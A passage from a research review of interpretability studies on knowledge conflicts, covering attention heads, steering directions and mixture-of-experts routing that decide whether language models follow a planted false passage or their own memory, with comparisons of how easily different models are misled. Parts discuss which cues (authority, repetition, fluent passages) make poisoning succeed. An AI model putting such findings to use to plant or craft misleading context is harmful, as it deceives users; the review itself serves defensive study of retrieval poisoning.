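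Within those blocks, a few heads accounted for most of the effect. Several in layers 7, 9 and 10 promoted "Google". Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of the total opposition to it. These two attend mainly to the word "Google" and lower its logit, rather than retrieving "Apple" from the word "iPhone". They don't specifically promote "Apple", which gains only because "Google" is suppressed.

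McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already examined the layer 10 head in detail and explained this behaviour in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word will be one that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves room for "war".

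They estimate that this process accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. None of the steps involves checking a fact, so the head would suppress a true word that the model was about to copy just as readily as a false one. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that strengthening such heads also makes models worse at repeating true statements.

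Ortu and colleagues strengthened the two heads by multiplying only each head's attention from the last token to the false word. They tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and chose 5, which gave the most true answers. This raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 small from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

This is a much larger gain for stored answers than Yu and colleagues achieved. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their broader set of topics, the wording of their prompts or their narrower change to the attention could explain the difference. The type of head probably matters too. Strengthening a head that carries geographical facts helps only if it carries the right fact, whereas suppressing the planted word works for any fact, as long as the true answer is the next most likely output.

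Some of the true answers behind the 50% may still be copied from the prompt, because many product names contain the name of the company, as "Microsoft Office" does. When Campregher and colleagues separated these cases, using a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of prompts with such a hint and on only 23% of the rest. The prompts were also meant to be ones the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 small could do this for only 5,179 of the 10,000. Properly selected prompts gave a similar rise, from 5% to 46%.

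Multiplying the attention by 5 is also a poor measure of how much the two heads matter in normal operation. Removing both from GPT-2 small lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The heads evidently have a large effect when amplified, but at their natural strength they change the answer to the true one on only about 3 or 4 prompts in 100.

### A direction that selects the source

Minder and colleagues objected that interventions on these heads gave only limited control in both directions, although they credit later work that switched off sets of heads with doing better. They reasoned that to answer from either source on demand, a model has to find the answer in its memory, find the answer in the context and choose between them. Heads that carry an answer are involved in the first two steps, so the researchers looked for where the model makes the choice.

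The method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model to use the context or ignore it. Most of the false contexts were full paragraphs written by a language model, which are much closer to a planted passage than a one-line false claim about a capital would be. One paragraph describes Bamako as the capital of Lima, and the prompt ends "Bamako, the capital of". The right response is "Lima" when the model is told to consider only the context, and "Mali" when it is told to ignore the context. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gets both responses right, so a model that always follows the context scores zero, as does one that always answers from memory.

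They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples of this task, and the resulting model reached a pair accuracy of 95% with explicit instructions. To find the layers that carry the choice, they saved the attention outputs at the last token from a run with one instruction and copied them into a run with the other. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which makes more than four billion possible sets to copy, so the search doesn't try them all. It adds layers from the bottom until the answer from the saved run becomes highly probable somewhere in the model, then drops the earliest layers for as long as that answer remains highly probable. If later layers make the answer less probable again, the search adds those too.

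Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from the context's answer to the stored one, or the reverse. The context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that these earlier layers were not supplying the answer itself. Minder and colleagues concluded that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use and that later layers act on it. Copying outputs between prompts with the same instruction but different answers supported this. The context's answer entered mainly in layers 24 to 28 and the stored answer began to enter earlier, though layer 24 was important for both.

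Next they tested whether the choice could be a single number. Let $h$ be the residual stream at the last token after layer 16, and let $u$ be a direction, a vector of length 1. The number $u^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along that direction. With $P = uu^\top$, which projects any vector onto the direction, the state splits into two parts:

$$h = (I - P)h + Ph.$$

The second part lies along $u$, and the first part is everything else. To find $u$, the researchers took two runs with opposite instructions and replaced only the part along $u$ in one run with the matching part from the other. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted $u$ to make the other run's answer as probable as possible after the swap, so $u$ was chosen for its control over the answer.

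Once they had the direction, they no longer needed a second run. They could remove the instruction from the prompt and set the value along $u$ to a constant $c$:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - P)h + cu.$$

For example, if $h = (5, 0)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the value along $u$ is 3 and the rest of the state is (3.2, −2.4). Setting $c = -6$ adds (−3.6, −4.8) to the rest, which gives (−0.4, −7.2). This changes the value along $u$ to −6 and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. *To Copy or Not to Copy* instead adds a difference between average states, which shifts every prompt's state by the same amount, wherever it started.

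Minder and colleagues changed one number at one layer, setting it to 6 to make the model follow the context and to −6 to make it answer from memory. They chose these values on separate examples. The change worked in both directions and gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83% with no instruction in the prompt, 12 points below the accuracy with explicit instructions.

The same direction also worked in models that had never been fine-tuned on the task. In the unmodified instruction-following model, it gave a pair accuracy of 73%, far more than the same model achieved with a written instruction about which source to use. In the base model, which has only been pretrained, it worked even better than in the fine-tuned model when the prompt began with ten worked examples. Without examples the base model scored 0%, which the researchers attribute to its lack of training in following instructions.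 The direction had little effect on a fine-tuned version of the base model. Still, its success in the unmodified models is good evidence that fine-tuning didn't create it.

Repeating the whole procedure on Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B produced a separate direction for each model. In Mistral, a value of −5 selected the context and 5 selected memory. In Gemma, 150 selected the context and −100 selected memory. The reversed sign in Mistral is arbitrary, because $u$ and $-u$ describe the same line. Raw values can't be compared between model families because their scales differ, so a reading of 6 could be extreme in one model and negligible in another.

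The steering results show that setting this value is enough to change the source of the answer, but not that a model's ordinary choices depend on the value when the prompt gives no instruction about the context. The researchers learned the direction from prompts with opposite instructions, so it might represent an order to use or ignore the context more than a judgement about whether the context is reliable. They leave open whether it affects other kinds of instruction-following. The distinction between an order and a judgement matters for poisoning because the models most likely to follow a planted instruction are often not the ones most likely to accept a planted claim.

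### What an easily misled model should look like

Attention heads and a direction that selects between the passage and stored knowledge could both be part of the same process. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice is in place by layer 16, and heads in layer 24 and above could then copy more or less strongly depending on that choice. None of the three studies tested this by measuring both in one model. The studies suggest different reasons why one model might be easier to mislead than another, and each reason has consequences that an experimenter could observe without examining the model's internals.

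| Internal difference in the more easily misled model | What its behaviour should show |
|---|---|
| Weaker memory heads | Poor recall without a passage, perhaps only on some subjects |
| Weaker copy suppression | Readier repetition of true passages as well as false ones |
| Selecting direction set closer to the context | Good recall without a passage, and much more resistance when told to ignore the context |

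If memory heads explain why some models are easier to mislead, the underlying difference may be in what the models know. A head can't promote the answer "23 episodes" in a model that never learned the number, so its contribution will be small wherever recall is poor. Closed-book accuracy might therefore predict vulnerability just as well as the heads do. The heads would add to the explanation only if two models knew the same facts equally well but one used that knowledge less when a passage contradicted it. Vulnerability could also vary by topic within one model. Since the best-studied memory head specialises in geography, a model could be easy to mislead about capitals but hard to mislead about company names.

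A model with strong copy suppression should resist false passages but also make poorer use of true ones. Poisoning experiments could test this by giving every model a correct passage on a question it can't answer from memory. A model that resisted the attack only through suppression should do worse than the others.

Suppression is hard to compare between models, though, because the head acts when earlier layers are about to copy something. The more a model copies, the more there is to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the main copying heads from GPT-2 small in a task that requires it to copy a name. The two suppressing heads then stopped working against that name, which accounted for 39% of the model's recovery from the removal. A model that copies heavily could therefore have the largest suppression score and still be the easiest to mislead. A fair comparison would have to measure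 how strongly each model suppresses a given amount of copying.

Ortu and colleagues' two models come closest to a comparison of this kind. GPT-2 small gave true answers on 4% of its prompts and Pythia 6.9B on 30%, and after the researchers strengthened the heads, both reached 50%. The equal scores can't show that the heads explain the original gap, because the researchers amplified two heads in one model and three in the other, with a multiplier chosen to produce as many true answers as possible. The heads would explain the 26-point gap only if their contributions before amplification differed by enough to produce it.

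The selecting direction makes a sharper prediction, once the values are on a common scale. Each model can supply its own scale. Record the average value along $u$ when the prompt says to ignore the context, when it says to follow the context and when it gives no instruction, and compute

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{plain}} - v_{\text{ignore}}}{v_{\text{follow}} - v_{\text{ignore}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the model treats an ordinary prompt as if it had been told to ignore the context, and a score of 1 means it treats the prompt as if it had been told to follow the context. As an invented example that borrows the steering values as end points, suppose a Llama model's readings average −6 when it is told to ignore the context, 6 when it is told to follow it, and 3 on the plain prompt, while a Gemma model's average −100, 150 and 0. Llama's score is 9/12 = 0.75 and Gemma's is 100/250 = 0.4, so Llama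 should be easier to mislead on facts that both models know. Moving both models to the same score should also remove most of the difference in their attack success rates. If a large difference remained, the cause would have to be how later layers respond to the value or how well each model knows the answers.

GPT-5.2 responded sharply to sceptical instructions, as one would expect if its selector favours the context by default but is easy to shift. Mistral-7B barely responded to the same instructions, which suggests that its selector is harder to shift. But direct injection is itself an instruction, so the sceptical instructions could have worked by overriding it, without making GPT-5.2 any more doubtful of the passages' claims.

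## Do these findings hold in other model families and larger models?

A measurement such as *s* can rank models only if it means the same thing in each of them. Suppose researchers have found a context head in a Llama model and then study a Qwen model. The same search method may work again, it may find a head with the same function, and the researchers may even be able to measure the strength of both heads on a comparable scale. Papers often describe any of these results as generalisation, but only the last could help rank models by how easy they are to mislead. If every model has context heads, their presence can't explain why some models adopt planted answers more often than others.

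### One search in eight models

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, ran the same search on eight models from the GPT, OPT, Pythia and LLaMA2 families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, the sentence "The capital of France is Rome" comes before a question about the capital of France. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence.

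The search relies on path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates the direct effect of one head. To score a head's support for the context, it takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it again with a meaningless token in place of "Rome", and save the outputs again.
3. Return to the original prompt and hold every head at its output from step 1, except the head of interest, which gets its output from step 2.

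The head's score is the amount by which this reduces the lead of Rome over Paris, averaged over many prompts:

$$S_c = [P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})]_{\text{original}} - [P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})]_{\text{patched}}.$$

A similar procedure hides the country instead of the planted capital and scores each head's support for memory. To push a model towards one source, Jin and colleagues switched off the heads that most harmed the answer from that source, usually about 5% of all heads. These are the shares of answers from each source, in per cent:

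| Model | Memory, before | Memory, after pruning | Context, before | Context, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | 40.5 | 95.0 | 59.5 | 97.0 |
| OPT-2.7B | 40.2 | 93.4 | 59.8 | 97.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.3 | 90.2 | 46.6 | 81.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7 | 95.0 | 40.3 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
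| LLaMA2-13B | 60.6 | 86.3 | 39.4 | 92.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 93.7 | 50.3 | 88.8 |

Pruning raised memory answers by 44.0 percentage points on average and context answers by 38.5 points. It worked in both directions in every model, which is good evidence that the search method transfers. Jin and colleagues call this cross-model generalisation, but they searched each model separately and used 200 examples to choose how many of its heads to remove. The search also found apparent memory heads and context heads in all eight models. That suggests both types are common, although any procedure that ranks a model's heads will put some of them at the top.

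The scores can't be used to rank the models because they are differences in probability, which depend on each model's starting margin as well as on the head.

The effects of pruning don't provide a ranking either. LLaMA2-13B relied on memory the most of any model before pruning and the least after it. Of the eight models, it also followed the context least often on capitals (39%) and most often on official languages (98%), so no single score could rank it correctly on both subjects.

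### Weaker effects in Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then ran them on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model they tested. The main results held in GPT-2 small and Pythia, although in Pythia the true answer did not show up most strongly at the subject of the sentence.

In Llama, one head in layer 27 clearly promoted the false answer, while several heads each weakly supported the true answer. The researchers switched off the layer 27 head and, separately, multiplied the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer by 5. Neither had much effect, and the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2 small, multiplying the attention of two heads by 5 had raised that share from 5% to 46%.

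Changing the prompt can affect a model's answers as much as changing its attention heads. Ortu and colleagues' prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, which encourages a model to finish the second copy like the first. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repetition with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the true answer on 50% of prompts instead of 5%, with no change to its heads. The two sets of prompts are not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but a 45-point gap is too large for that to matter much.

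Strengthening the two heads as well gave 64% true answers, 4% false answers and 32% that were neither. Copying of the false answer nearly stopped, but the true answer often didn't replace it, as one would expect from heads that only suppress copying.

The opening of the prompt also had some effect. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 5.0% of prompts that began with "Redefine", 6.4% of those that began with "Assess", 3.4% with "Fact Check" and 1.9% with "Review". After the researchers strengthened the heads, the share ranged from 31% to 50% depending on the opening.

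Campregher and colleagues varied the sentence structure instead. For example, they changed the false claim to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and left the second sentence as it was. GPT-2 small then gave the true answer on 22% of prompts, and strengthening the heads raised this to 77%. When both sentences had the "Consider" form, strengthening the heads raised it from 0.5% to 45%. True answers increased in all nine combinations of sentence structures they tried. The heads therefore have a similar function across these wordings, but the size of their effect depends on both the model and the prompt.

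### Heads that change sides with the subject

A prompt's topic also affects which heads matter. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic and found that more than half concerned vehicles or computers, where product names often contain the right answer. Strengthening the two heads made true answers outnumber false ones only in those two categories and in internet and telecoms. The most influential heads also differed slightly in some less common categories, such as arts and law. A second dataset showed even weaker effects, although only 228 of its prompts were usable.

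Campregher and colleagues traced the variation mainly to the type of answer, such as a place or a language, and much less to the type of subject. In GPT-2 small, each main head varied in strength but always favoured the same answer, planted or true. In Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they examined, some heads switched between the two. One in layer 24 favoured the planted answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language.

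That head contributed only 0.03 to the margin on average, but the standard deviation was 0.78, so it had a considerable effect on individual prompts. A researcher who compared models by their heads' average contributions would miss this effect, and would get different averages from a different mix of questions.

Campregher and colleagues suspect that attention heads become more specialised as models grow. They acknowledge that comparing GPT-2 small with Pythia can't establish this, because the two models come from different families and differ in more than size. Their prompts also mostly concern locations, languages, organisations and people, so the results offer little guidance on which heads would matter for a question about the number of episodes in a television series.

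### Heads that serve both sources

Jin and colleagues proposed that memory heads and context heads may have mutually exclusive roles. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that the most influential heads often contribute to the use of both memory and context. The study covered six base models, the largest of which was Llama 3 8B, and did most of its detailed analysis in Gemma-2b. Its false contexts were either a single sentence or a fluent paragraph with supporting evidence.

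When the prompt contained a single false sentence, removing each of four heads in Gemma-2b raised the probability of the planted answer by 0.11 to 0.18. These were the largest increases from removing any head, and they suggest that all four heads favour memory. When the prompt contained a fluent paragraph instead, removing two of the same heads lowered the probability, by 0.13 and 0.17, so those two now supported the context. A score from one-sentence prompts can therefore have the wrong sign for the kind of text an attacker plants.

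The effects of intervening on individual components were also not additive. With the fluent paragraph, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful component raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24. Intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten interventions helped when applied alone. Adding up individual scores would therefore give a poor estimate of a model's overall tendency to follow the context.

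Li and colleagues use a small theoretical model to show how a head could come to have two roles. The model has two layers with one head each, and it must learn two tasks. In one it recalls the answer that goes with a subject, and in the other it copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The second head ends up doing both. When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the model gives the recalled answer if

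$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and otherwise copies. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how much attention the head pays to the word it could copy and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly the head then promotes the copied answer and the recalled one. If $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, for example, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 5.4, so the model copies. It does so even though the head promotes a recalled answer twice as strongly, because the head pays more attention to the word it can copy.

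The model also shows why removing several heads can backfire. The second head needs information from the first to copy, and without the first head it switches to recalling the fact. A researcher who labelled both as context heads and removed them would lose the recalled answer as well. Real models have far more heads, so this example shows that standard training can produce heads with two roles but doesn't show how common they are.

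Li and colleagues also retested Jin and colleagues' pruning method and concluded that heads found with questions about capitals work mainly on closely related subjects. This fits their results for Gemma-2b, where, with one-sentence false claims, pruning raised accuracy on official languages from 24% to 73% but on company headquarters only from 1% to 22%. In LLaMA2-7B, however, accuracy on headquarters rose from 1% to 74%, so how well heads transfer between subjects seems to vary between models too.

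Pruning also lowered Gemma-2b's average accuracy on prompts with no false statement from 78% to 61%, so the removed heads evidently helped the model answer even when there was no conflict.

Some heads do behave consistently. Li and colleagues' method keeps only heads that help, or do no harm, under every type of context in a small set of examples. It then runs the model twice, saving these heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. When the context was a fluent false paragraph, this raised Gemma-2b's average accuracy from 0.2% to 73%. Researchers comparing heads between models would do better to start with heads selected for stability than with those that score highest on a single type of prompt.

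### Did the logit lens miss the heads in Llama?

Dotsinski and colleagues raise the possibility that the weak results in Llama 3.1 8B reflect the logit lens, which they used to choose which heads to change, more than the model. Earlier research suggests that the logit lens is unreliable in larger models. In Llama, it showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, while the last layer accounted for about half of both answers' logits. If these readings were wrong, the researchers may have strengthened the wrong heads.

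Li and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, a close relative, support this explanation. They measured how rescaling each head changed the final probabilities, then used those measurements to choose a small set of heads to rescale together. With one-sentence false claims, average accuracy over six subjects rose from 11% to 77%. When the heads were chosen by Jin and colleagues' path patching, which also measures changes in the final output, accuracy rose to 78%. The prompts and the number of heads differed from those in Dotsinski and colleagues' experiment, so this is not a direct retest. Still, Llama 3.1 8B probably has influential heads that the lens-based ranking missed.

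A newer model can rely on fewer heads than an older one. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines conflicts between facts within a model's memory. It found that patching more than the top 2% of heads brought little further gain in Qwen3-4B (2025), while the relevant computation in GPT-2 XL (2019) was spread over many more of its 1,200 heads. Conflicts between memory and a retrieved passage could involve different heads, but the result is a reason not to assume that Llama's apparent lack of specialised heads is typical of newer models.

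If the lens did miss the important heads, comparing models would be harder, because a tool that works well in Pythia and badly in Llama could make Llama's heads look weak when they are not. The lens may still be adequate for coarser patterns. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) applied it to 31 models from four families and found that the planted and stored answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. For individual heads, it would be safer to patch each one and measure the change in the final margin, which doesn't require reading the middle layers.

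### Directions that don't carry over between tasks

Minder and colleagues had to learn a new direction for each model, so their results show that the method transfers between families but not that the readings are comparable across models. They also did not establish whether a model uses the direction without steering. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this for a related direction that tracks how authoritative a claim sounds, in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*

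Their prompts made the same claim with high or low authority. For example, one prompt said "The grass is definitely purple", and another called that claim an unverified rumour. The model then chose among twelve colours. To find the direction, they used only prompts in which the claim was true, and subtracted the model's average state under low authority from its average state under high authority. Context and memory agreed on those prompts, so the direction could not simply reflect which source the model had chosen.

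The researchers then turned to false claims and exchanged values between matched prompts. With $u$ for the direction, $z_H$ and $z_L$ for the values along it under high and low authority, and $h_L$ for the low-authority state, the new state is

$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)u.$$

This exchange replaces the low-authority prompt's value with the one from its high-authority partner and leaves the rest of its state unchanged. The researchers also made the opposite exchange, and repeated both at eight layers. Every value came from an ordinary run of the same model, whereas steering often sets a value the model might never reach by itself.

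Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the shares of high-authority and low-authority prompts on which the model follows the context, and let the arrows mark the shares after an exchange. The researchers measured

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}.$$

The score was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. The formula adds the movements of the two rates, so a score of 100% means that the rates meet, and a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. In Qwen, each exchange therefore moved the rate about a third of the way to the other rate, on average. For example, if a model follows the context on 90% of high-authority prompts and 14% of low-authority ones, closing 68% of that 76-point gap would leave about 24 points, such as 64% against 40%.

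The evidence is strongest for Qwen. Shih and colleagues also tried control directions with the same statistical spread as the model's ordinary activations. In Qwen, the effect was seven times that of the strongest of these controls, but in Llama it was only 1.2 times as large, and in OLMo it was barely distinguishable from the control's. They also chose the layers in Qwen and reused them in the other models, so those layers may suit Llama and OLMo less well.

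Each of the three percentages is a fraction of that model's own response to authority, so they don't rank the models by how easily they are misled. A model that hardly responds to authority could have a high gap closure, and a model that follows every passage regardless of authority would have no gap to close.

The direction responds to several cues that attackers could use. In both Qwen and Llama, a direction learned from one cue (source credibility, cited evidence or apparent consensus) also steered the answer when the prompt used another of these cues. First-person confidence was an exception in Qwen, where changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered the answers on only about 1% of prompts.

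A direction learned from one task worked much less well on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the only model in this test, the direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction learned from materials. On colour questions, the materials direction closed 21% of the gap, compared with 74% for the colour direction.

The values did transfer between the two tasks. Inserting values from colour prompts along the materials direction closed 68% of the gap, and average values worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The model seems to represent high and low authority similarly in both tasks, but along different directions.

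A direction can also track authority accurately but have little influence on the model's answers. Directions learned from questions about US states distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in questions about countries, and vice versa. But exchanging values along them at any single layer hardly changed the answers. Exchanging values at one layer is a weaker intervention than exchanging them at eight, so a stronger intervention might still have changed the answers.

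These results limit what *s* could measure. A direction learned from capital cities might give a clear reading on a question about Chicago Fire but have little effect on the model's answer. To compare models, researchers would need to check that the direction affects answers in each model and on the kind of question the attacker targets.

### Models above 30 billion parameters

Most of this evidence comes from small models:

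| Study | Largest model | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | LLaMA2-13B | Removing heads |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Strengthening or removing heads |
| Campregher and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Strengthening heads |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Removing or rescaling heads |
| Shih and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Exchanging values along a direction |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Logit lens only |

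Experiments on individual attention heads are possible in larger models. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the causal effects of individual heads in Qwen2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 70B. However, those experiments tested inference from information in the prompt, with no conflict between context and memory.

Comparing how easily models are misled is much easier than fully explaining a large model, because one reliable measurement that works in every model would be enough.

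Many recent large models also have a different structure, called mixture-of-experts. Each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. Researchers can still experiment on attention heads in these models, but they can also look for differences between models in which experts are selected.

Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that help a model use its context. They studied four models, the largest being Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters in total. They retrained only the routers on questions paired with passages and recorded which experts the retrained routers chose most often.

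One of their tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the right answer in a passage with a false one and counts the false answer as correct. After retraining, Mixtral's exact-match score rose from 16% to 64%, and the other three models improved by 29 to 55 points. In two of the smaller models, the researchers switched off the experts that the new routers favoured. Scores fell by 73% in one and 44% in the other, more than when they switched off the same number of originally chosen experts.

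The same experts can evidently support very different rates of context-following, depending on how the router uses them. But the low starting scores don't show a preference for memory, because before retraining Mixtral scored only 21% even on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test whose passages contain the right answers. Some of the improvement on NQ-Swap probably came from learning to give answers in the expected form. The experiment also identifies experts that a retrained router tends to select, which may not be the ones that determine how the original model handles a false passage.

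Bai and colleagues also found that, after retraining, two of the models attended more to the passage, and especially to the answer in it, in their middle and later layers. The choice of experts in earlier layers could therefore cause a difference in what the attention heads copy. If so, a study that measured only the heads would wrongly attribute the difference to them.

*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) describes steering still larger models through their experts, including GPT-OSS-120B, which has 128 experts in each layer and uses four for each token. The steering was meant to change how the models reason, not which source they rely on. In Pereira and colleagues' poisoning experiments, GPT-OSS-120B gave the attacker's answer about 17 points more often than Llama 4 Scout. Both are mixture-of-experts models with open weights, so researchers could run the same internal tests on both to see whether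 anything they measure explains the gap.

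## Is following context over memory a stable trait of a model?

Comparing the internals of GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout is worthwhile only if the 17-point gap between them persists when the prompt changes. Even if a new wording made every model follow its context 20 points more often, their order would stay the same and there would still be a lasting difference to explain. A change in the order would be a more serious problem, and there is some reason to expect one, because Zhurekbay and colleagues found that the most effective attack differs between models.

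### One false sentence, 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on capital cities with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. The models range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and many come in versions from before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, converse or reason. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and 1,928 about athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages. They counted an answer as coming from memory if its first ten tokens contained the true answer, and from the context if those tokens contained the false one.

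Changing only the question, while keeping the same false statement, changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital. With the wording above, it almost never did (0.0%). It did so 71% of the time when the prompt ended "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time when it ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest change from wording as 80 percentage points, but the full results show a change of 95.

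Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. In their results, rewording the question can change which of two models relies more on memory. Large swings within one model would not be enough to establish instability, because all the models could shift together. With the original question, GPT-2 XL gave the memorised capital about 31% of the time, far more often than Qwen3-14B. With "Of course", Qwen3-14B gave it 95% of the time, while GPT-2 XL can have reached only about 48%, because rewording never moved a GPT-2 model by more than 16.4 points.

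Changes unrelated to the statement's credibility also affect how often models prefer the false answer. When 128 tokens of text about plant cells separated the false statement from the question, Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital on 93% of prompts instead of 29%, while Ministral-3 Base 3B preferred it 39 percentage points less often. When the false statement appeared twice, every Pythia model preferred the false capital on 85% to 97% of prompts. The smallest Pythia model preferred London on 97% of prompts even when the sentence said that the capital was *not* London, which looks more like copying a word than accepting a claim.

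A coherent false passage had a more uniform effect. Replacing the sentence with one of Li and colleagues' fluent false passages made context answers more common in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. These are the shares of context answers for some of the models, over all six kinds of fact, in per cent:

| Model | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base 8B | 39 | 97 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 8B | 44 | 76 |
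| Qwen3-14B | 49 | 96 |
| Pythia-160M | 71 | 82 |
| Ministral-3 Base 8B | 76 | 97 |
| GPT-2 medium | 94 | 95 |

Qwen3-Base 8B followed the false sentence less often than any other model but tied for the highest rate with the passage. Across all 31 models, the rank correlation between the two rates is 0.03, so a model's rank on single sentences doesn't predict its rank on passages. One reason is that 27 of the models score between 90% and 97% with the passage, so small changes in score can easily reorder them. But attackers plant passages, and most of these models follow passages at nearly the same rate.

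The three Ministral-3 Instruct models differ from the others. They followed the passage on 71% to 76% of prompts, while the Base version of each followed it on 97%. The gap appears at 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so it is the best candidate in this study for a lasting difference between models. Some of it could be an artefact, because a model that gives wordy replies may not reach an answer within ten tokens.

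### Five models, three situations

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* covers larger and more recent models. It uses 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and the false document is a single assertive sentence, for instance one that names the wrong director of a film. In one condition the model sees only the document and the question. In another it first answers the question unaided, and the next message says that a new source disagrees and presents the document. In a third, which uses 100 of the questions, the prompt warns that the document may contain errors and tells the model to use its own knowledge instead. The last three columns give the share of responses that followed the false document, in per cent:

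| Model | Correct with no document | Document alone | After committing to an answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Of the five models, DeepSeek V3 followed the document least after committing to an answer, and most when told to use its own knowledge. Judged on only one of these results, it would seem either the most resistant to the document or the most easily swayed by it.

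The change in DeepSeek's own behaviour looks larger than it is because the two figures are counted differently. The 53.4% is a share of all responses, including the 25.5% in which DeepSeek, after committing, gave neither the document's answer nor its own. The last column appears to leave such responses out, because a breakdown of the same data by popularity gives only 63% for DeepSeek and 5% for GPT-5.5. Without the "neither" responses, DeepSeek followed the document about 72% of the time after committing (53.4 / 74.5) and 71% when told to use its own knowledge, so its behaviour hardly changed. Its rank changed because GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini responded strongly to the instruction and DeepSeek didn't.

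By the same arithmetic, Gemini gave neither the answer in the context nor the one from memory on about half of the 100 questions, which partly explains its low score in the last column.

Following context over memory seems to involve at least two properties: how readily a model follows a document by default, and how far an instruction can change that. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek behave almost alike by default but respond very differently to the instruction.

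### Knowledge and size

In the five-model study, once the models had committed to an answer, the popularity of a question's subject clearly affected how often four of them followed the document, but it barely affected Gemini. Llama followed the document on 85% of questions about obscure subjects and 54% of those about well-known ones, and DeepSeek's rate fell from 64% to 43%. GPT-5.5's fell from 94.6% to 71.0%, although the paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.

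When the document came alone, as a retrieved passage usually does, popularity hardly mattered except in Llama. GPT-5.5 answered 279 of the 450 questions correctly without a document, yet it failed to follow the false document on only about 7. It must therefore have adopted the falsehood on at least 272 questions it could answer, so ignorance does not explain why this model, at least, follows a false document.

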